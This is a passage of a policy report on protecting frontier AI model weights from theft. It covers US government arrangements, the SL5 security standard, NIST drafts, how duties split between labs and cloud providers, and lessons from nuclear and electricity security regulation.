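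Like the executive order's review, these agreements cover what a model can do. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in software or explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. They need little more than a way to send it questions, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. Testing how well a lab guards the weights requires attacking its network, staff and buildings. If the weights are on a cloud provider's machines, the provider has to agree too.

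NSA's hacking tests measure how much harm a thief could do with a model, not how easily someone could steal it. Two labs' models could get identical scores even if one lab keeps its weights on an isolated network and the other lets hundreds of engineers download them.

The wording of NSPM-11 makes this confusion more likely. AI developers usually use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, while security staff use it to mean trying to break into a system. The memorandum's "joint AI red-team exercises" could mean either. An exercise in which NSA and a lab try to trick a model into writing malware would fit the description but teach them almost nothing about weight theft.

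Capability tests would do much more for weight security if their results determined the level of protection a model must have. Foreign intelligence services will want a model that NSA judges exceptionally good at hacking, so it would make sense to require something like SL4 for it. Under the executive order, crossing NSA's threshold only makes a model eligible for early government access, and the developer can leave its security unchanged. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help make biological weapons or automate AI research might fall below it and still be well worth stealing.

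The 30 days also come too late to protect the snapshots from training, because they fall just before a model goes to trusted partners. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development, but has little reason to if the decision brings no help with security.

The review could even increase the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems may attract attackers. The order requires government access to follow "appropriate" rules on cybersecurity and insiders, but it doesn't specify whether access means a connection to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights. A connection would be much safer because the developer could cut it off afterwards.

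### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the day after the NSPM-11 deadline, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had just ordered federal agencies to use it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

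The four leaders give the task force considerable political reach but little direct experience of protecting company networks. The heads of NSA, CISA and CAISI are not among them. Ferguson's presence could also make labs wary, because his commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a lab's frank account of its security failings might be useful evidence.

The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members asked the president's council of science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Weight theft could fall under cybersecurity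 or model control, or the advisers could leave it out.

The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but they did divide up some work. Michael will build a system for labs to report incidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on an industry accord. Because Clayton is also one of the four officials NSPM-11 directed to build partnerships, he is better placed than anyone else to connect the accord with those partnerships.

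### The accord and the cloud providers

The accord is a one-page pledge that AI executives agreed over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, names six signatories: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It asks developers to do four things:

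- set up strong internal controls on their models
- give a dedicated team the job of running them
- hire an outside auditor to check that they work
- form an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement

Google is the only one of the three largest cloud providers that signed the pledge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were both at the lunch, but their companies did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Anthropic has signed without Amazon, one of its main hosts, and OpenAI has signed without Microsoft. Musk's signature covers another of Anthropic's hosts.

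The accord is mostly about how models behave, so the missing signatures matter less for weight security than they seem to. The internal controls that Deutscher describes track dangerous abilities, check that models meet safety requirements and stop models from launching cyberattacks. None of these would stop a technician from copying a model's weights. The outside auditor could help if a lab also asked it to check weight security, but the accord sets no penalties or timetable, and Trump has called it only "morally binding".

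The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon could matter more later. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If they discuss weight theft without those two companies, the labs could agree on rules for server rooms they don't control.

The accord is weak evidence that its signatories would agree to anything more demanding. Stan describes Zuckerberg as its main author. Zuckerberg had discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then sent round a draft that Huang helped to promote. The six therefore signed a text that came largely from one of them. It contains no deadline, no government inspection and no promise about theft, and Zuckerberg called it "a start".

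### Choosing a lead agency

By late 2026 the work on AI security looked like this:

| Task | Who leads it | Source of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models the pre-release review covers | NSA's director | Executive Order 14409 |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Executive Order 14409 |
| Build security partnerships with willing companies | War, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA, jointly | NSPM-11 |
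| Write baseline AI security practices for national security agencies | War, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA, jointly | NSPM-11 |
| Test models by agreement with developers | CAISI | Agreements with labs |
| Follow up the accord | The Director of National Intelligence and the National Cyber Director | Super Intelligence Force |
| Build an incident reporting system | A Pentagon official | Super Intelligence Force |

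A lab that wanted to take part in everything would deal with seven offices. Microsoft or Google can assign someone to each, but a younger company may have only a handful of people who understand both government and security. Funding is also uncertain, since the executive order relies on existing budgets and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

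Four bodies could plausibly lead on weight security. The table compares them. Its last two columns are judgements, because nobody has published a survey of which agency the labs prefer.

| Candidate | Expertise | Power over a private lab | Secrecy | Likely trust from labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign spies and the most advanced hacking | None, though it sets rules for government national security systems | High | Respect for its skill, unease about its motives |
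| CISA | Defending company networks and buildings | None, though it can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies | Low, and it publishes much of its advice | Fairly good, if it has enough staff |
| CAISI | What frontier models can do | None, since it works by agreement | Moderate, as test results can stay private | Good where it already has agreements |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence priorities and coordination between agencies | None | High | Largely untested |

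Judged on expertise, NSA has the strongest claim to be in charge, because neither CISA nor CAISI can find out alone how the best foreign intelligence services work. NSA also already has a role in nearly every part of the June directives. The main objection to putting it in charge is that intelligence agencies want to use these models themselves, and NSPM-11 requires them to do so without delay. A lab may reasonably wonder whether the NSA staff who inspect its defences will also report on what its next model can do.

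NSA is also part of the Pentagon. If it were the only route to government help, Anthropic would depend for its security on the department it has been fighting in court. This is the best argument for keeping more than one route open, even though it means more meetings and some duplicated work.

CISA would be a more comfortable partner because its normal work is voluntary help to companies, and it does no spying. It also knows about physical security, which labs need. But CISA lost some of its testers in 2025, and it depends on other agencies for intelligence about the most capable attackers. If it led, it might spend much of its time asking NSA for permission to share that intelligence.

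CAISI understands the technology best and has the least reason to frighten a lab's researchers. Giving it the lead would partly restore the arrangement in NSM-25. But its work is testing models, which doesn't teach anyone how to catch a spy or secure a server room. CAISI could still use those tests to tell the other agencies which models most need protection.

Unlike CISA or CAISI, the Director of National Intelligence can settle disputes between intelligence agencies and make foreign spying on AI labs a higher priority for all of them. But the director's office can offer a lab's security team little day-to-day help, and a task force led by four officials with other full-time jobs can't be on call around the clock.

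Because none of the four can order a lab to protect its weights, trust matters more than it would in a regulated industry, and even the most expert agency can do little for a lab that refuses to let it in. That favours CISA or CAISI as the labs' usual contact. NSA would supply the intelligence and the hardest tests, and the Director of National Intelligence would make sure that it did. The case for NSA as the lead would be stronger if Congress made protection compulsory, because labs could no longer refuse to work with it.

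### How Britain divides the same work

The United Kingdom divides responsibility by type of problem. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, advises companies on protecting their networks. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on buildings, staff and insider threats. The AI Security Institute, in the government's science and technology department, tests what models can do.

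A lab in London can therefore usually work out whom to ask. Questions about network monitoring go to the cyber centre, and questions about a suspicious job applicant go to the protective security authority. The AI Security Institute's name is slightly misleading, since it works mostly on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

The British arrangement also suggests that an agency can be both expert and open. The cyber centre is part of an intelligence agency, so its staff can use secret information without asking another department for it, yet it publishes advice for ordinary businesses. Some American labs would dislike the centre's ties to an intelligence agency for the same reason they might be wary of NSA.

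A single theft of model weights could still involve all three British bodies. If a spy bribed an engineer to send a new model out through a poorly monitored network, each body would cover part of the problem. But Britain has far fewer frontier developers to look after than the United States, the main one being Google DeepMind, so a few officials who know one another can probably make up for gaps between the organisations. That would be much harder in Washington, where seven offices deal with several rival labs and the companies that host their models.

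## What security standard would they all build to?

Suppose a lab rents a data centre under a contract that requires the cloud provider to use "industry-standard security". A spy breaks in through the small computers that manage the servers, then copies the weights. The lab says the provider should have kept those computers on a separate network, and the provider replies that its competitors don't do that either. Neither a court nor an auditor could easily say who failed, because the contract didn't specify what the provider had to do.

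A written standard turns the general duty to protect model weights into specific requirements that one company can promise to meet and another can check. It also makes expensive security easier for labs to accept, since each can see that its rivals have taken on the same costs. AI data centres had no established standard of this kind in July 2026, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

Labs have been choosing from a mixture of security standards. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six sources, including RAND's security levels, a general US catalogue of controls, and an accountants' standard for checking service companies. Two labs can therefore both claim to follow recognised standards while protecting their weights quite differently. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the US government to develop common standards.

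### What existing standards leave out

Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 and compared them with five existing documents. Two were general catalogues of security controls: SP 800-53, from the US standards agency NIST, and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27002. The others were CISA's security goals for companies, NSA's advice on deploying AI systems, and the payment card industry's rules. Several of RAND's measures had no detailed standard in any of them, including:

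- monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights
- software that regularly tries to copy the weights out, to test whether the defences stop it
- continual checks for intruders on every device with access
- monitoring systems that most employees cannot reach
- vetting of investors
- four independent layers of security

Monitoring access to the weights is probably the most serious gap. An ordinary log might show that an engineer's program opened the weights file, but that happens every time someone runs the model. The security team needs to know whether the program then ran the model or copied the file. A lab that wants its cloud provider to help watch for copying has no standard wording to put in the contract.

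The comparison shows that gaps exist but not how large they are, because Mitch and colleagues published only the most critical ones and gave no total. One item on their list, putting leak prevention ahead of the company's other goals, is an attitude that an auditor could hardly measure. The comparison also stops at SL4, so it doesn't cover the measures RAND proposes against the most capable states.

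A review by the Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't define weights or training runs as critical data, and that the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or tampering with a snapshot. A provider that has promised to report any "breach of customer data" could dispute whether a copied snapshot counts. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards such as SP 800-53 instead of writing a new standard.

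### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the highest of RAND's levels. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said the group had around 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100. Members include government specialists, data centre companies and security engineers from frontier labs.

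The draft thanks the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others. The list was provisional, and being on it doesn't imply endorsement. It names nobody then working for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, although cloud providers and chip makers would do much of the work.

The standard is meant to defend against OC5, RAND's most capable class of attacker. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to keep that model off the internet. An important limit of the standard is that a lab could not serve customers from the protected network, which has no public services.

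#### How an overlay works

The standard, called the SL5 overlay, is a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can therefore see exactly what is new. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires entrance chambers with two sets of interlocking doors at places the organisation chooses. The overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area, and adds guidance on sensors that detect someone following an authorised person through.

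The draft overlay covers 43 controls from 10 of NIST's control families. Fourteen concern purchasing and suppliers, more than access rules, buildings and staff combined. A lab that carried out all 43 would still not reach SL5, because the draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce. The full standard will add most of the controls the Pentagon already requires for secret data in the cloud.

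#### Networks and weights

The design has a protected network with no outside connections, and smaller "weight enclaves" within it. The enclaves hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training and the software that runs the models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in the enclaves, and nobody can develop code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents run most experiments outside the enclaves, in the rest of the protected network, where the rules are looser.

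Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave it. The limit is meant to stop weight theft even if every alarm fails, provided the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. If the results use up too much of the limit, the lab can process them inside the enclave first, for example by sending out only a model's answer without its long intermediate reasoning.

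Each enclave must stay within one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A finished model of two terabytes fits on one drive, so moving it is fairly easy. Training one model across several sites is much harder, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train together almost in real time. The SL5 rule would forbid such links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might instead exchange updates once a day by courier, but they call the idea speculative.

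#### Buildings and staff

The building rules come from the government's rules for its secure rooms, or SCIFs. Protected areas, called red zones, have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. How many of the SCIF rules apply depends on whether the lab is guarding only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas. Two labs with quite different buildings could therefore both claim to follow the standard.

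Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a private version of the US security clearance form, and people at the top two levels also have interviews, as do their referees. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

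The company's own security chief decides whether its building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. It is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the decision, because a cloud provider under pressure to open a site on time would be certifying that site itself.

#### Ready by 2028

The Task Force wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 without having to adopt it now. Its draft gives labs up to six months to adopt SL5 once they decide to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the group's host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months. Shielded buildings and chip redesigns come first because they can't be completed in that time, whereas a lab can change its access rules or signing procedures within it.

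Even this schedule may be too late for its main purpose. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic thinks they could arrive in 2027. The institute thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate research before anyone reaches SL5. A lab in that position would have to choose between using its most valuable model with weaker protection and leaving it idle.

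### The government's drafts and RAND's SL3 standard

NIST is developing standards for AI data centres because the AI Action Plan called for them. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, a July 2026 workshop on the subject has organisers from NIST's computing laboratory, CAISI and the Pentagon's supercomputing programme. The agenda lists talks on the SL5 Standard, an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026).

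Guo works for the computing laboratory and Tomlinson for CAISI. Their draft, SP 800-239, came out a few days after the workshop and was open for comment until 25 September. They divide AI data centres into four zones: computing, storage, user access and management. They also compare the centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance, describe the threats, and suggest basic measures such as logging every request to a model and requiring a person to approve critical actions.

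One of those threats is what Guo and Tomlinson call a "trust dilemma" between the owner of a model, the company that runs the data centre and the customers who use it. The owner fears for its weights, the customers fear for their data, and the operator fears that either might run malicious code on its machines. Shared accelerators make this worse, because if the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory after one job, the next customer might be able to read what is left.

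The draft is useful groundwork, but it would be hard to cite in a contract as a standard. It gives few measurable requirements and doesn't grade attackers as RAND does. It also leaves out buildings, power and cooling equipment, suppliers and staff, which NIST is covering in separate work. The SL5 draft concentrates on several of those, so each document covers some of what the other leaves out.

RAND and CAISI have apparently not published the texts of the other two standards. The agenda credits the SL3 standard to Jair Aguirre of RAND and the CAISI framework to Tomlinson. Guo and Tomlinson describe a wider effort to cover the whole data centre, and CAISI's framework is probably part of it.

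| Document | Written by | Attacker | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | SL5 Task Force | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Voluntary, and the group has no official authority |
| Draft SP 800-239 | NIST's computing laboratory and CAISI | Criminals, insiders, industrial spies and states, with no set level | Voluntary for companies |
| SL3 standard | RAND | Criminal groups and insiders | RAND cannot bind anyone |
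| Data centre framework | CAISI | Not public | Probably voluntary, since CAISI works by agreement |

The workshop agenda lists no SL4 standard. This omission is awkward because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both recommended roughly that level for models that can automate AI research. To follow this advice, a lab would have to work from RAND's 2024 list of measures.

### Who would carry out six of the controls

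The SL5 Standard addresses most of its instructions to "the organization" and does not divide them between a lab and its cloud provider. The NIST catalogue leaves that division to contracts, which must identify the parties responsible for security. The table shows one way to divide six of the controls for a lab that rents its data centre.

| Control | What it requires | Main responsibility | Who else has to act |
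|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights | Developer | Nobody |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Hardware caps the data leaving an enclave | Cloud provider, which runs the device | Developer, which sets the cap |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Only staff at the highest level enter without an escort | Cloud provider, which runs the doors | Developer, which approves the people |
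| SR-9(1), tamper protection | The chip maker guards against tampering from design onwards | Hardware supplier | Nobody |
| PS-3, staff screening | Background forms, interviews and repeated checks | Developer | An intelligence agency, to check secret records |
| SC-13, encryption between sites | Certified encryption devices on every link | Cloud provider | NSA, if the lab wants the strongest devices |

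Four of the six need two parties. Two of these involve the government only because the private version may not be good enough. Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need government help with it. The best encryption devices, which NSA certifies, are available only to the government and its contractors, so the draft specifies a lower grade that any company can buy. The other two would need the lab and the provider to cooperate every day, whatever the government did.

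#### The cap on outgoing data

Only the developer knows how big its weights are and how much data its researchers need to take out, so it should choose the cap on outgoing data. The provider controls the network equipment, so it should enforce the cap. Suppose the contract sets the cap at 10 gigabytes a day, but a thief copies a two-terabyte model in a week, which takes nearly 300 gigabytes a day. If the records show that the developer had asked for a higher cap, the developer is at fault. If the cap was still set at 10 gigabytes, the provider's device failed to enforce it.

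The two companies could reach that answer only because their contract gave a number and both kept records. The SL5 draft gives no number for the cap and doesn't say how often to test it, so a lab could adopt the control word for word and an auditor would still have nothing to measure. The developer and provider should agree on the cap and how often to test it before the provider receives any weights, and neither should be able to change the cap alone.

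#### Repairs in the red zone

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The provider's technicians have to replace it, and if they lack the highest sensitivity level, someone who has it must escort them continuously. Keeping two such people on site day and night would take at least nine staff working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. The contract has to say which company employs the escorts. If the provider does, the lab has to trust people it didn't choose, but if the lab does, every repair has to wait for its staff.

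#### The chip maker's share

Tamper protection is the hardest control for a lab to enforce, because only the chip maker can build it in during design and manufacture. The draft tells buyers to test a sample of accelerators, for example by checking that a server can't read an accelerator's protected memory. Such tests can show that a security feature works but can't rule out a hidden back door.

Current chips don't meet the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated, while SL5 requires accelerators to do this themselves. Chip makers have to include such features before a design goes to the factory. If they decline, neither the lab nor its cloud provider can comply, even if their contract requires it.

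Another of the 43 controls requires accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, which stops an intruder at the data centre from installing a malicious version. This gives the chip maker even more responsibility, because a thief who stole its signing key could make malicious firmware that every accelerator would accept. Storm-0558 exploited a stolen Microsoft key in much the same way. The contract should also cover how the chip maker guards its keys and how quickly it must warn customers if it loses one.

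### Cost, speed and the danger of deciding too early

The most obvious objection is the cost. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a national programme and estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. It wants the government to own them and companies to help run them, as companies do at some national laboratories. To address the cost objection, it proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These sites could test the design and, in an emergency, house a model found after training to need stronger protection.

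The institute also argues that developing the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, since labs needn't use every tool straight away. This is convincing for research and for chip features, whose cost many buyers would share, but less so for buildings. A lab that builds a shielded data centre in case it needs one has already spent most of the money, and a lab that waits can't reach SL5 in six months.

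Lost productivity may deter labs more than construction costs do. Researchers in an enclave would have to wait for tests and signatures before running new code, and any training across sites would be drastically slower. The best way to limit these delays is to apply the strictest rules to only a few models. The SL5 Standard lets each lab decide which models need its protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, recommends stronger security for internal models that pose more risk than the best public one. That would spare most researchers the delays, but the newest model is the one they most want to work with.

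Some security engineers doubt that adding controls to an ordinary data centre is the right approach. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) found that adding them has "limited upside". Comer and Young favour purpose-built sites with fixed software, no networking and very few people, run more like factories. SL5's enclaves are partly like this, since they run only approved software, but researchers still need to get new code into them. A factory-like site would suit a finished model better than one that researchers change every day.

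Rules could also be written too early. Mitch and colleagues warn that NIST's usual process may be too slow for AI, but that a faster one could lock in methods before good practice has emerged. For example, the SL5 draft already requires labs to screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. The draft acknowledges that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers, so a lab could pass an audit on this point and still be almost unprotected.

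Mitch and colleagues recommend pilot projects and interim guidelines for new measures such as egress limiters. This is sensible for anything that depends on how AI systems work, but many of the building rules are much more settled. The SCIF rules date from 2010 and the test requirements for stray signals from 1992, so labs and cloud providers could start designing buildings to them now with little risk of choosing the wrong method. Accelerators are harder because they take years to develop and researchers are still working out how best to isolate them. Chip makers will have to commit to a design before anyone can be sure it is right.

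## What do nuclear, electricity and chemical security rules show?

None of the AI data centre standards written so far is compulsory, so a lab that finds one too expensive can ignore it. The US government has already made other private companies pay for security that they would not have bought on their own. Its rules for nuclear plants, the electricity grid and chemical sites are useful comparisons, because a security failure in any of them could badly hurt people outside the company. (Other American rules work through contracts and mostly protect information.)

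Mitch and colleagues call such a system a compliance regime and divide it into four elements:

- **leadership and capacity**: a body with the legal power, expertise and staff to run the regime
- **requirements**: what companies have to do
- **verification**: how the body finds out whether they have done it
- **enforcement**: what happens if they haven't

They found that when one of these elements was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. American health regulators, for example, at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patients' records. When the regulators started auditing a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

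The table shows how the three regimes for physical sites combine the four elements.

| | Nuclear power | Electricity | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A federal agency | An industry body, with a federal agency's approval | A federal agency |
| Requirements | Defeat a defined attacker, and follow many detailed rules | Ten security standards | 18 outcomes, which each site chooses how to achieve |
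| Verification | Inspections and mock attacks | Audits | Review of each site's plan, and inspections |
| Enforcement | Fines, and in extreme cases closure | Fines | Orders to correct faults, until the law expired in 2023 |

### Nuclear power: a defined attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives plants a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. The details are secret, but plant owners know them, so they can work out how many guards to hire, and inspectors can judge whether there are enough. RAND's attacker classes could serve the same purpose for AI labs, but currently each lab decides which class to prepare for.

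The NRC also tests each plant with mock attacks every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how they work:

1. Inspectors walk round the site and study where the guards are and how they plan to respond.
2. They play out possible attacks on a model of the plant.
3. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write attack plans aimed at the plant's likely weak points.
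4. A mock attacking force tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The weapons are simulated, and a second group of guards protects the plant from any real attack in the meantime.
5. The plant fixes any serious weaknesses, with temporary measures in place until it has done so.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises at 18 sites. The guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the remaining exercise, they prevented the worst outcome, but the attackers reached some of the equipment.

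Plants did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers even though owners had strengthened their defences for the tests. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants now fail each year. The NRC's own counts are slightly better, with eight failed exercises from 2018 to 2025 and none in two of those years.

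This is the best evidence that any of the three regimes improved security, particularly since Lyman, one of the NRC's harshest critics, says plants have improved significantly. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests have changed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC assumed a larger attacking force, which should have made the tests harder. But in 2014 the NRC cut the number of exercises it led at each plant from three to two, so each plant had one fewer chance to fail.

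The NRC gave all eight failures its lowest grade, "very low" security significance, which requires no further action once the plant has corrected the fault. The tests probably helped mostly by showing plants their weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators across their cases used punishments sparingly and usually gave companies a chance to fix problems first.

### Enemies of the United States

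Roughly speaking, a nuclear plant's owner protects it from criminals and saboteurs, while the state handles war. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a 1967 regulation usually cited as 10 CFR 50.13, exempts companies applying to build and run a reactor from providing features or measures specifically to protect it from attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else.

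The division is less clear in practice. Although al-Qaeda was surely an enemy of the United States, plants still have to be ready for a ground assault by terrorists. But Lyman points out that the NRC has never required them to defend against jets or drones. The division therefore seems to depend more on what attackers can do than on who they are. Plants are responsible for attackers that a private guard force could reasonably beat, and the government is responsible for the rest.

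Dividing duties by the attacker's capability makes sense for model weights too. A lab often can't tell whether an intruder works for a criminal gang or a foreign government, and may not find out for years. If its legal duty depended on the answer, it wouldn't know how much security to buy. A duty based on capability would let it plan for any attacker with the resources of RAND's OC4 class.

The exemption for enemies of the United States would work badly for weights, though, because it would excuse labs from defending against foreign governments, the most serious threat they face. A foreign government that attacked an American reactor would be starting a war, so such attacks are very unlikely, and the armed forces help to deter them without guarding every plant. But governments routinely spy on foreign companies.

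An exemption also needs someone to take over where the company's duty ends. Anthropic's security policy already excludes attacks by the most capable states. This is similar to the exemption in 10 CFR 50.13, except that the company wrote it itself. No government agency has agreed to stop those attackers.

### Weaker tests and looser rules

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to stop running the mock attacks. The NRC will finish the current three-year round in 2028, then instead watch each plant carry out a single exercise of its own. NRC staff had recommended a milder change, with two exercises and the option of giving plants a bigger role in planning them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners also approved cutting resources for security inspections by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing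 Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

In June the agency proposed loosening the requirements as well. Under NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), it would:

- drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant
- let plants rely partly on the police for an armed response, or entirely if the commission approves
- cut tactical drills from four a year to two
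- have each guard take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year
- judge security by whether it prevents a dangerous release of radiation, instead of whether it prevents serious damage to the reactor core

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. NRC (2026) says the package would replace decades-old prescriptive rules with ones that focus on credible risks. Some of the changes are reasonable. Requiring a fixed level of lighting matters less if modern sensors can detect intruders in the dark, and some new reactor designs may not be able to release much radiation whatever an attacker does.

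Lyman objects that under the new definition, a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not count as sabotage. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, because plant managers would run both sides.

The two changes are more dangerous together than either would be alone. An inspector can check a rule that requires ten armed responders by counting them. When the rule requires only "enough" responders, the best check is a realistic mock attack, but the plant will now design that attack. Mitch and colleagues similarly conclude that flexible rules need an independent body to check that a company's choices are adequate.

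The new requirements had apparently not taken effect by late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order to reform the NRC. The decision to end the NRC-run tests has already been made. Congress wrote those tests into law in 2005, and Lyman calls the decision to replace them "legally dubious". He also says the industry had wanted to run its own exercises since before 2001. A regulator of AI labs would probably face similar pressure, and a law requiring independent tests might not withstand it.

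### Electricity: rules drafted by the industry

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which protected the mock attacks, also allowed compulsory security rules for the electricity grid. Power companies depend on one another, so poor security at one can cut off another's customers. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario blacked out more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to agree on voluntary standards.

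Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC had no power to make them. It had asked for that power, but Congress granted it only in 2005, after the 2003 blackout, the grid's largest. Under that law, the industry drafts standards through NERC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, which makes them legally binding. NERC can fine companies that break them. Its security rules are called the critical infrastructure protection standards.

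The fines can be large for security regulation. In January 2019 NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of these standards. A fine of that size would hardly affect a frontier lab. In the earlier example of a firm that declined a $2 billion security programme, a fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to change the firm's decision, even if the firm were certain to be caught.

NERC did not publicly name the company it penalised in 2019. Naming it might have helped attackers find a weak target, but secrecy also spared the company some embarrassment. The NRC has a sensible compromise. It publishes whether a plant has any security findings above the lowest grade but keeps the details secret. A similar notice could alert customers and investors to a serious problem at a lab without revealing how to steal its weights.

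NERC also runs the electricity industry's ISAC, its centre for sharing warnings. The centre is separate from the staff who enforce the standards, so that a company can ask for help without reporting itself to the people who could fine it. An AI regulator that also wanted labs to share warnings would need the same separation, because a lab that noticed an intruder would otherwise have a good reason to keep quiet.

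There is less evidence that security improved in electricity than in nuclear power. The electricity rules were still compulsory in 2025, when Mitch and colleagues compared the regimes. The failure of the voluntary standards suggests that legal force was necessary. But a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that NERC's standards didn't fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. A company could therefore pass its audit without having some useful protections. Mitch and colleagues also found too little public data on companies' security to judge which regime works best.

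A common minimum security standard would help protect model weights, even though AI labs depend on one another less than power companies do. A theft from OpenAI doesn't automatically make Anthropic's weights easier to steal, but a spy service that wants any frontier model can pick the worst-protected lab. The grid's rules are also a good model for dividing duties, because they cover the separate companies that generate, transmit and distribute power. Rules for weights could similarly give cloud providers their own duties instead of holding labs responsible for data centers they don't run.

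### Chemicals: outcomes instead of instructions

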